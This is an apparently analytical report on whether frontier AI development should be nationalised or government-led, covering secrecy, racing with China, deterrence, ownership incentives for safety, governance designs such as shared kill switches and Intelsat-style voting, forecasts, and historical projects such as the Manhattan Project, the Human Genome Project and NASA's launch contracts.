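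Secrecy also reduces outside checking. Researchers and customers find faults in a commercial model after its release, but a secret project might never release its models, so only insiders might ever see them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which takes no position on whether to centralise, describes internal checks that would have to replace outside ones. Technical staff would report to the leadership at fixed intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Staff could also lodge formal objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and internal auditors would examine the project's risk management. All of these people would still work inside the project, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the checks were working.

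Chessen and Martell count only 11 deaths from nuclear power in the United States in 70 years, yet the industry lost the public's trust, partly through its association with nuclear weapons. They fear that a secret, militarised AI project would make the public distrust AI too.

### Racing at home and abroad

A merger could still be worth these drawbacks if it ended the race among American companies. Aschenbrenner worries that competition will push them through the most dangerous period without stopping, and that at least one will neglect safety. He would like the leader to be able to use some of its lead to delay a training run, perhaps by three months, when the safety tests look doubtful. Companies would have to negotiate such a delay, while a single project could decide on it alone. A single project would also have a larger lead, since pooling the companies' chips would bring a one-time gain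 of about a year.

That gain depends on other countries not responding, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence relies on rivals accepting either permanent inferiority or the risk that the Americans lose control of the system, without trying to prevent it. A project of that size would be difficult to hide, and China could start its own or sabotage the American one.

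In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought argues that merging the Western projects would reduce racing among them but could intensify the race with China. It finds the net effects on racing and security unclear. It leans against centralising, mainly because a single project would concentrate power.

China might also win a race between national projects. Chessen and Martell point out that AI now depends on huge construction projects, which China is good at. China planned to build 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and each year it adds five times as much power generation as the United States.

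Those who favour a project can answer that China is already racing. Harris and Harris cite Chinese infrastructure plans worth about $250 billion, adjusted for purchasing power, which they say could be seen as a first move towards a national superintelligence effort. On this view, American restraint would gain nothing if Beijing has already decided to race. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such talk helps to create the danger. It draws on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting an issue as a threat to survival. It also argues that Aschenbrenner is too pessimistic about international cooperation and gives too little thought to a pause in development.

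Events in 2026 partly support the objection. The Cairo Review describes how each side interprets the other's partial steps as militarisation. Chinese analysts regard Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and its engineers' work inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit the state's use of AI. They could also point to the former NSA director on OpenAI's board and to American executives who compare AI to nuclear weapons. American analysts often describe China's private developers as effectively nationalised because the state steers them so closely. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that those developers are deeply involved with the Chinese military. This may understate their involvement, since the House report has an annex on the developer Zhipu and the military's Cyberspace Force.

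All this evidence is about analysts, and the two governments' leaders may think differently. But The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing would consider taking firmer control if American developers crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. It lists a Chinese breakthrough among the events that could push Washington to do the same. Either government could unintentionally prompt the other to take firmer control, and an openly declared AGI project would be a much stronger signal than anything either has done so far.

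Tighter American control could help China commercially as well. After the US government temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, foreign customers had a new reason to prefer downloadable Chinese models, which Washington cannot switch off.

### Deterrence as an alternative

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that the great powers deter each other from seeking AI dominance. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to dominance would disable the rival's project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, if that failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. Since every great power could do this, none would expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The threat is to strike before the project is finished, unlike the threat in nuclear deterrence, which is to retaliate after an attack.

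The scheme depends on knowing how close a rival is, which is hard to judge from outside. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better training method or a model that a developer uses only internally. A state might act too late if it waited for clear evidence, or start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it acted on weak evidence. Sabotage might also only delay a developer, particularly one with copies of its work at several sites.

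Deterrence also conflicts with the highest security levels. A project that reached SL5 would keep out most of the spies and saboteurs that deterrence depends on, leaving rivals few options except physical attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do want to protect weights, especially from terrorists and other rogue actors. But the better a government project met Aschenbrenner's standard of security, the less a rival could learn about the project and the more the rival might fear it.

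The Cairo Review prefers direct talks. The two governments discussed a dialogue on frontier models at their summit in Beijing in May 2026, mainly because of Mythos. OpenAI's head of global affairs has suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Cairo Review expects narrow agreements at best, for example on reporting incidents and keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists. Even for those, it argues, the talks would need to include people who know the technology from inside the laboratories.

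## Safety incentives, accountability and concentrated power

A company and a government agency with the same researchers, chips and security for the weights could still take different risks with the finished model, partly because they gain different amounts from cutting corners. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses a mathematical model of this difference to examine when a state should provide a public service itself and when it should pay a contractor. Its main example is prisons.

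### How ownership changes a manager's choices

Contracts can't cover every situation, and whoever owns the facility decides what happens in the situations they leave out. Economists call this power "residual control". Without these gaps, ownership would hardly matter, because the government could demand the same things of a contractor as of an employee.

In the model, one manager runs the facility and can put effort into two things. Cost-cutting effort, e, saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e). Quality effort, i, brings improvements worth β(i) after the cost of carrying them out. Leaving aside the fixed value of the basic service, society's surplus is:

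surplus = c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

The government can see what the manager does but could not prove it in court, so no enforceable contract can depend on it.

A private manager owns the facility and can cut costs without anyone's approval. The manager keeps all the savings, and the government bears the loss of quality. The manager profits from improving quality only if the government agrees to a higher price, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally.

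A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The government could also replace the manager and still use some of the manager's ideas. Only a fraction λ of the gains depends on keeping the manager, so the manager gets half of that fraction. The harder the manager is to replace, the closer λ is to 1.

Each manager adds effort until the return on the last unit equals its cost. In the conditions below, c′(e) is the extra saving from a little more effort, and b′ and β′ are the corresponding changes in b and β.

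| Case | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public owner | (λ/2) × [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2) × β′(i) = 1 |

The private owner's first condition omits b′(e), the marginal damage that cost-cutting does to quality, so a private manager ignores this damage and cuts costs too much. A public manager takes the damage into account but earns little from any kind of effort, and so does too little to cut costs or improve quality. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower.

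Suppose c = 4√e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5, and the damage is half the saving, so b = 2√e. The private manager chooses e = 4 and i = 1, for a surplus of 8 − 4 + 4 − 4 − 1 = 3. The public manager chooses e = 0.0625 and i = 0.25, for a surplus of about 2.2, so private ownership is better in this example.

If the damage is instead 95% of the saving, then b = 3.8√e. The private manager makes the same choices as before, because someone else bears the damage, and the surplus falls to −0.6. The public manager almost stops cutting costs, and the surplus is about 1.75.

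| Arrangement | Surplus if damage is 50% of the saving | Surplus if damage is 95% of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5 | 4.0 |
| Private | 3 | −0.6 |
| Public, λ = 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.75 |
| Public, λ = 1 | 3.75 | 3.0 |

With λ at 0.5, public ownership overtakes private ownership once the damage is more than about five-eighths of the saving. (Hart and colleagues assume that damage does not level off as cost-cutting increases. The square roots here break that assumption to keep the arithmetic short, but the net saving still has diminishing returns, so the method works.)

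The last row is relevant to AI because few people have managed a very large training run. A government that hired some of them could not easily replace them, so λ would be near 1 and public ownership would be better in both columns. But the managers in the model work harder because they can bargain for half of the value they add. The federal pay scale would not let government managers collect that share, so their incentives would be closer to those in the row above.

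### Safety as the quality that no contract covers

In frontier AI, the quality at risk is safety work that nobody can specify in advance. A contract can require a developer to run a named test, but it can hardly specify how long staff should investigate an odd result, how hard they should look for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of, or how much doubt should delay a release. A developer could skimp on all of this to save time and computing power without breaking the contract. Hart and colleagues note that regulation can also be treated as an incomplete contract, so the argument applies even to a company that sells nothing to the government.

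Prisons show how this can happen. In 1995, Tennessee compared a private prison with two state prisons and rated the quality of all three as very high. But over 15 months, the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the state prisons reported 21 and 51. The prisons may have recorded injuries differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that a similar process has taken place in AI. The founders of both companies feared what corporations such as Google would do with the technology and promised to develop it for everyone's benefit. In Schneier and Sanders' view, market incentives then turned these companies into the kind of corporation their founders had feared. If they are right, good intentions at the start are a weak safeguard. Their argument is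 a judgement about motives, though, so it would be hard to test from outside.

Competition can correct private incentives when customers can judge quality, because a supplier who lets quality fall has to accept a lower price. Hart and colleagues expect this to work well for schools and less well for hospitals, where patients often can't tell whether a hospital left out some care to save money. AI customers soon notice if a model writes bad code, but they are much less likely to notice that it could help someone build a weapon, and the weapon's victims might not be customers.

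Hart and colleagues favour private companies for designing weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is very valuable, but they favour the state for running armed forces. Their extreme case is a private company that owns the nuclear arsenal and threatens to withhold it in an emergency unless the government pays a huge sum. A government that suspects one of its generals of treason can dismiss the general at once, but it could not act against the company until the company broke its contract, which might be too late.

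Today's models are mostly like the weapons in this comparison, because a government can test a model and buy another if it performs poorly. A system that could run a country's cyber operations or replace much of its police would be more like the army. So someone who accepts the whole argument could support private development now and public control later.

### Where the model fits badly

The model has one supplier and one buyer, and neither can switch to anyone else. Frontier AI has several developers, and the race among them makes private development worse than the example suggests. But a government project racing a rival state would also have a reason to hurry, and its officials might discount the damage much as a private owner does.

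The basic version also assumes that the government wants what is good for society. Hart and colleagues later drop this assumption. They find that corrupt politicians privatise too much, because they can sell a facility cheaply in return for a bribe, while politicians who reward their supporters with jobs privatise too little. A government that wanted AI for surveillance or propaganda would be a worse problem, because it might count some of the harm as a benefit.

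Catastrophic harm also violates another assumption, that cutting costs never does more damage than it saves. If the damage were one and a half times the saving (b = 6√e), the private surplus in the example would fall to −5. The public manager would stop cutting costs entirely, and the public surplus would stay at 1.75. This looks like a strong case for public ownership of anything that could cause a catastrophe.

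However, the result depends on the government seeing the damage. In the model, both sides observe the manager's actions and their consequences, even though a court can't verify them. With frontier AI, developers may not know whether a shortcut was dangerous, and officials usually know less than developers. A government that can't see the damage won't take it into account. The model therefore supports public ownership only if the government understands the systems and wants to avoid harming people with them.

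### Who can hold the owner to account

Shareholders can put pressure on a company by voting out directors, customers by leaving, employees by resigning, and people it has harmed by suing. A company that sells shares to the public also has to disclose more about itself. Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit.

Most of these pressures do little to promote safety. Shareholders generally want profits, and lawsuits usually come after the harm. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) expects shareholders in an AGI company to care about more than money, because its products could greatly change their own lives. But many people own shares through funds and leave the voting to fund managers. Bostrom cites 2017 research that found three asset managers controlled about 25% of the votes in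 the largest American listed companies.

A government answers to voters, legislators and courts, who can in principle demand much more than shareholders can, but secrecy weakens public, legislative and judicial oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Bostrom points out that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that officials hid part of the project's funding in a secret account, and that the public never debated whether to build, test or use the bomb.

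Even if the government could not hide an AI project, it could classify the test results and plans, and voters would be unable to judge how well the project was run. Belfield also blames secrecy for some Cold War panics, when American officials feared "gaps" in bombers and missiles and few people could check the claims.

### The fear of a few people in control

These weaknesses would matter more if AI became powerful enough to keep its owners in power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate much of intelligence, policing, propaganda and military work, and could make coups easier. A small group of officials with sole control of such a system would need far fewer people to obey them.

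The same fear applies to company heads. Senator Bernie Sanders has asked whether "a handful of billionaires" will determine humanity's future. Schneier, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, agrees that the concentration of power, wealth and control among technology oligarchs is the most urgent risk from AI, but rejects Sanders's proposal that the government take half of the leading companies' stock.

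At present, a government can regulate, tax or prosecute a company, but nobody inside the country has comparable power over a government that turns AI against its opponents. This is a good reason to keep AI development separate from state power, but it holds only while the state remains stronger than the developers. A company with a decisive lead in AI might no longer have to obey the state. Officials and executives might also work together, in which case separate ownership would protect people very little.

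### The case against state control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks public ownership would damage prosperity and freedom. Nobody knows in advance which technical ideas will work, so he wants many companies to try different ones and risk their own money. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and methods to support, and he expects them to protect the existing ones.

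Thierer draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the board that regulated American airline routes and fares. Kahn had argued that a commission responsible for an industry comes to identify the public interest with the companies it relies on. He concluded that the only way to help passengers was to abolish his own agency, and worked with Congress to do it. Thierer expects AI companies under state control to put their effort into pleasing officials in the same way.

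Thierer worries most about free speech. People increasingly use AI to find and produce information, and officials with power over AI companies could influence what the companies' models tell people. He cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. The government has also used a special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. Thierer would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulations, and he expects America to compete better with China by staying open than by copying its methods.

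Thierer's evidence on political interference is strong, because it comes from the government that would own the AI. His argument about innovation is less complete, because state projects do not always stifle new technology. As Belfield mentions, the internet and GPS both began in US defence programmes. General regulations would also leave the gaps that Hart and colleagues describe, and competition could lead companies to exploit them.

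### The case for public ownership

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) treats public ownership as a question of sovereignty. He argues that AI could take away the public's jobs, freedom and lives, and that the public cannot see what the companies are doing. A senior researcher at Anthropic has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but still works there. Ackerman thinks a democracy cannot let the people who profit from such a risk decide whether to take it.

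He also doubts that the companies can write their own rules. Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm anyone below the limit. That reading is unfair, since a threshold for banning a product doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. But the company did propose the limit on its own regulators.

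Ackerman's *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, which he wrote for Forever Wars a year earlier, uses the industry's own claims to argue for government control. Executives say that America's security depends on AI, and Sam Altman has compared it to the atomic bomb. If they are right, Ackerman says, AI is too important to leave in the hands of a few billionaires. He expects the companies to ask for public money when the investment boom ends, and he wants the government to take control of them then instead of rescuing their owners. He would pay the owners no compensation, whereas France paid large sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s.

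Ackerman is most persuasive about legitimacy. Voters never chose the people who now make these decisions, and a company that the state cannot let fail has already shifted some of its risk onto the public. His plan is weaker on what happens after the takeover. He wants to preserve democracy, but he relies on broad presidential powers, which a later president could use for other purposes. He admits he has no full programme for using these powers.

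Thierer trusts competition to restrain companies, and Ackerman trusts democratic politics to restrain the state. Each has better evidence against the other's safeguard than for his own. Several researchers have tried to design an AI project that would not depend on competition or democratic politics alone.

### Internal brakes on a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress, in addition to the reporting and dissent channels described earlier. The project would need the board's approval to train a new model or expand an existing model's permissions. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, the project would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe.

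It suggests sending urgent warnings through a network modeled on CRITIC, which carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Another unit would plan for emergencies abroad and for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

A board like this would address the main weakness of secret projects, because someone with technical knowledge could say no. But the executive branch would still employ the staff and guard the buildings. The board could restrain only a president willing to obey it, unless the law stopped the president from dismissing its members and courts or Congress learned quickly of any breach.

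### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom would keep AGI development in companies and spread their ownership as widely as possible. In his "open global investment" model, people, pension funds and governments worldwide, including those of rival powers, could buy shares, with any one country perhaps limited to 20%. The host government would regulate the companies and could halt unsafe work, but would promise not to confiscate them. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was a small step toward this arrangement.

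He argues that this would be fairer than it sounds. A project owned by the United States would leave out 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a national project, even if every American had an equal say in it. Both are extremely high, and people too poor to buy shares would have little influence under either arrangement unless a government or charity invested for them.

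Votes could also be much more concentrated than ownership. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, others ten and others 1,000, and founders might receive the 1,000-vote shares. If those made up 1% of all shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes (1,000 ÷ 1,099). Bostrom wants voting rights to be spread widely too, but the design would need a strict rule to ensure this.

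A company could make confiscation harder by keeping some data centres and model weights abroad. It could also build its data centres to run only while enough countries kept sending them coded messages, so that a group of countries acting together could shut them down. These measures would also hinder a government takeover that voters wanted. Bostrom accepts this because he wants the company and the government to be able to block each other. If a company tried to seize power with its own AGI, regulators would still have to notice in time to stop it.

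### Sharing control with allies

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership led by the United States, with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He ranks it against private and national projects on seven criteria.

| Criteria | Allied project | National project | Private project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy; safety | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Avoiding harmful races; peacefulness; resistance to misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
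| Security | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Feasibility | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria and last on feasibility. If every criterion counts equally and the ranks are added up, the allied project has the best (lowest) total, 10, and the private and national projects tie at 16. The ranks are Belfield's own judgements, and they do not show how large the differences are. A project that is very unlikely to happen would also be a poor choice, however well it did on the other six criteria.

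Belfield's main argument about power is that a president would struggle to persuade several governments and companies to join a secret plan. The partners would have to share evidence about risks, and someone might object. Yet he expects the American government to make the final decisions and only inform or consult the others. Their real power would be the threat to leave and take their money, staff and part of the chip supply chain with them. That threat would be strongest while the project still needed new chips and weakest once it had built AGI.

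Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) considers what formal voting rights Washington might accept. Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members, so the United States could block any decision but could not make important ones alone. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The network reached every inhabited region within five years.

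A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), adapts these rules. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Releasing model weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founders Forethought suggests, the United States would need at least five others to agree. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and contract the project's work to one or more existing companies. Countries that stopped their own frontier training would get a share of the equity even if they did not join.

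Forethought tentatively prefers this project to the other feasible options, mainly because the project would have time to slow down without letting one country control superintelligence. Forethought worries about bureaucracy and concedes that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less. The ban on outside training creates the extra time, but it also removes competitors who might expose a mistake or limit an abuse.

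Intelsat's members renegotiated their agreement after a few years, and from 1973 the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes. A country that controlled superintelligence would have far less reason to accept such a loss of control, so Forethought adds physical safeguards. The leaders of each founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, which could be unlocked only with the participation of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, so the switches would have to keep working even if American engineers tried to remove them.

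## What past projects and structured forecasts say about a government-led project

All of these designs depend on a government deciding to lead a project. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, whose strict definition of a government-led project appeared earlier, ran a workshop in 2025 to estimate how likely that is in the United States. They work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and published the results in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*.

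### How the workshop worked

For the forecast, Anderson-Samways and Delaney chose a milestone that someone could at least in principle check. They called it AIR-10, an AI system that makes leading research teams progress ten times faster on algorithms and model designs. Faster work on chips or on the engineering of large training runs doesn't count. An ideal test would randomly assign teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 or for one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which teams had used the new system. If nobody ran such a test, a panel of experts would decide whether the milestone had been reached.

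Participants had to assume that AIR-10 would first be developed in the United States by the end of 2035, and then estimate the probability that a US government-led project would build and acquire it. Their answers therefore don't indicate how soon such a system will arrive or whether China might build one first.

The organisers listed 82 people and invited 26, of whom 11 came. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy with experience at organisations including the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. The organisers deliberately mixed the two groups because superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, have beaten subject experts over periods of about a year, but few of them know how the US government buys technology.

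The three-hour online workshop followed a method called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). After some training, each participant wrote down probabilities and reasons alone. They then saw the others' answers under pseudonyms, looked at data on past technologies, debated their differences and gave final estimates. They didn't have to reach a consensus, and they changed their estimates little after the discussion. The headline figure is the unweighted average of the 11 final estimates.

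Participants also gave a 90% interval around each probability. The organisers asked them to imagine an ideal forecaster with all the available information, and to give the range they were 90% confident would contain that forecaster's probability.

### The estimates

| Outcome, if AIR-10 first appears in the US by 2035 | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Any government-led project | 34% |
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% |
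| One willing private contractor | 9% |
| One government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalisation partway through the project | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% |

The average 90% interval for the main question ran from 11% to 61%. Forecasters averaged 28% and policy experts 40%, though in groups this small one or two people could account for much of the gap.

Companies would do a lot of the work even if the government led. In the contractor and compulsion cases, which account for 12 of the 34 percentage points, the whole project stays inside a private company. Cases where a single government laboratory finishes the model account for only 8 points. Belfield likewise considers nationalisation or a fully state-run project very unlikely, because of the cost, the legal challenges, American ideology and the state's lack of capacity.

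Three participants thought national security could push the government into a project, particularly if China seemed close to matching American AI. But four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government acted. Three expected officials to acquire the system only after a company had finished it. That would not count as government-led, so 34% probably understates the chance that the government ends up with the first AIR-10 system.

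The consortium came out ahead partly because the category was broad and because four participants doubted that the government would want to pick a winner among the companies. One added that a consortium might need coordination more than money from Congress.

Participants estimated a 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project (53% among experts, 40% among forecasters). Multiplied by the 34% chance that the government leads, this gives roughly a 16% chance of military or intelligence control overall. The military has a larger budget and stronger support in both parties than the Energy Department, but the Energy Department has more high-performance computers, and a civilian project might find it easier to employ foreign researchers.

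All these estimates predate the events of 2026. The NSA's use of Mythos strengthens the national security argument for a government project, but another year without one makes it more likely that companies will develop advanced AI first.

### Lower odds on Metaculus

Anderson-Samways and Delaney compare their result with the 13% probability that Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, gave to a government project developing "transformative AI". In July 2025, forecasts on what appears to be the same question, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), stood at 15% for government and 76% for a for-profit company. The options added up to 106%, so the government's share was about 14% after scaling the total to 100%.

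Forecasters on a related Metaculus question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI...* (2021), put the chance of a government project at 10% when 90 people had answered. In 2026, when 97 people had answered, the forecast was 11%.

Metaculus does not restrict either question to the United States or to the years before 2035, so its figures are not directly comparable with the workshop's. Still, its forecast for "part of a government project" is much lower than the workshop's, although one would expect a higher number because the condition is looser. The data on past technologies explain a little of the gap, since eight of the 11 workshop participants raised their estimates after seeing them. Those increases were small, so most of the gap probably comes from who took part.

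Another Metaculus question, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020), had a median answer of November 2027 in October 2025. By 2026 the median was February 2028, with a range from July 2026 to July 2033. Metaculus users forecast the first general AI for November 2030. So they seem to expect a national project to start more than two years before AGI, but a company to build AGI first. Different people answered each question, but the combination is reasonable because launching a project is much easier than overtaking the companies.

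### Thirty-five past innovations

Participants saw data on 35 technologies developed in the United States. Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted the technologies into reference classes (groups of past cases that resemble the one being forecast) and counted how many in each class met their definition of government-led.

| Class | Government-led | Why AIR-10 might belong |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | 78% | Frontier AI is very expensive |
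| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | It is hard, and success is uncertain |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It can do both good and harm |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It would affect most industries |
| Past AI developments | 23% | It is AI |

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of class. Giving past AI 80% of the weight and megaprojects 20% yields 0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 78 = 34%, which is also the workshop's average. Reversing the weights yields 67%. Participants could also use a statistical tool that estimated how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership. With all five classes weighted equally, it gave 59% for AIR-10, but the 90% interval ran from 21% to 88% because thirty-five cases are too few for a precise estimate.

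Two common explanations for why the government led so often in the highest class apply less to AI. One is that only a state could afford megaprojects, but private money pays OpenAI's computing bill for 2026, which is already above 0.1% of GDP. The other is that investors avoid ambitious projects with uncertain payoffs, but they haven't avoided AI. The 78% and 63% therefore deserve less weight than the 23%. The dual-use class is more relevant to AI, because the government's interest in weapons doesn't depend on who can raise the money.

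The list also leaves out technologies that several countries developed, such as electricity, railways and the car. Private firms did much of that work, so including these technologies would probably lower the government's share of general-purpose technologies. And because the list contains only innovations that worked, it can show how often the government led successful projects, but it omits any government programme that spent billions and produced nothing. To judge how well governments do the job, one has to look at particular projects.

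### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December, and the army tested one in July 1945. The first cost estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), by the Congressional Research Service. That was about 15 times the first estimate.

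General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, made most of the decisions with a few committees of officers and scientists. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) describes how they decided in November 1942, before anyone had achieved a chain reaction, to build full-scale plants for three unproven ways of making bomb fuel without building pilot plants first. DuPont, which Groves wanted for the plutonium plant, thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. Skipping the pilot plants went against normal manufacturing practice and led to repeated shutdowns. When copper ran short, the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for its magnet coils.

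Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1.89 billion of spending to the end of 1945, of which 84% went on the fuel plants and related works at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and 4% on Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb. Private contractors built and operated much of the system. For example, Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman ran it.

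The state contributed mainly by paying for several expensive gambles at once and giving them priority over everything else. Secrecy helped by letting Groves ignore ordinary politics as long as the White House backed him. In February 1944, congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department unlimited funding for the project while knowing almost nothing about it.

Secrecy worked less well against foreign spies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have drawn from nuclear history, cites work by Toby Ord on how Soviet spying undermined the Manhattan Project's security. The race with Germany was also partly imaginary, since Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, before Roosevelt gave the American one his final approval.

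### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project is a better comparison of public and private work, because both attempted the same task at the same time. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department started it in 1990, with money from Congress and a plan to read all human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. Laboratories in other countries joined, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for a large part of the work. Anderson-Samways and Delaney left the project out of their data because it was international.

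In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. The public project mapped large pieces of DNA first and then read each piece. Celera broke up the whole genome at once, read the fragments with new machines and used computers to reassemble them.

The public project's leaders responded by moving their original 2005 completion date up to 2003 and promising a rough draft sooner. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. The public project finished in April 2003 at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

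The tenfold difference in price overstates Celera's advantage, because the public budget also paid for maps, better methods and the genomes of other species. The public project's laboratories posted their data online every day, and Celera used those data in its own assembly. It seems fairest to conclude that competition from Celera sped up the public project and that the public project's work lowered Celera's costs.

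Ownership also affected research after the race. Celera charged for access to its data and restricted how it could be used until the public project had sequenced the same genes. The economist Heidi Williams later estimated that these restrictions reduced follow-up research and product development on the affected genes by 20% to 30%.

### NASA's launch contracts

NASA had usually designed its own rockets and paid contractors' costs plus a fee. In 2006, under its administrator Michael Griffin, it instead offered companies fixed payments for reaching agreed milestones toward carrying cargo to the International Space Station. NASA expected the companies to put in their own money and let them keep the rockets. SpaceX received $396 million in milestone payments, and its Dragon capsule reached the station in May 2012. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise enough private money, so NASA dropped it in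 2007 after paying about $32 million and gave its place to Orbital Sciences.

NASA later estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in the traditional way would have cost nearly $4 billion. SpaceX had spent about $300 million.

The Space Launch System is an example of the older approach. Congress ordered the rocket in 2010 and told NASA to reuse contracts and parts from the space shuttle where practicable. It was supposed to be ready by the end of 2016 but first flew in November 2022. NASA's inspector general put the cost of each of the first four missions at $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground systems. The comparison somewhat favors SpaceX, because the Space Launch System can lift several times as much as a Falcon 9 and is meant for the Moon, but the rocket's size doesn't explain the six-year delay or why Congress chose the parts.

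Fixed prices don't guarantee success either. In 2014 NASA promised Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion to carry astronauts. SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020. Boeing did so in 2024, and its capsule had such serious thruster problems that NASA brought it home empty. Because NASA had hired both companies, it could still use SpaceX to carry astronauts.

### What carries over to AI

In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein observed that almost every week someone called for a new Manhattan Project, for problems such as cancer or solar power. The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s. The government spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars on that research over 35 years, about as much as on the other two combined, with results that most people considered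 less successful. According to the comparison, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each responded to a military or strategic threat, had one clear goal, and had the government as the customer, whereas energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted and depended on private buyers wanting the results.

Frontier AI falls somewhere in between. There is a perceived threat from China, but the goal is much vaguer than building a bomb, and most customers are private. AGI has so many definitions that it might never be clear when a project had finished. A narrower project, such as an AI system for defending military networks, would come closer to the conditions under which the government did well.

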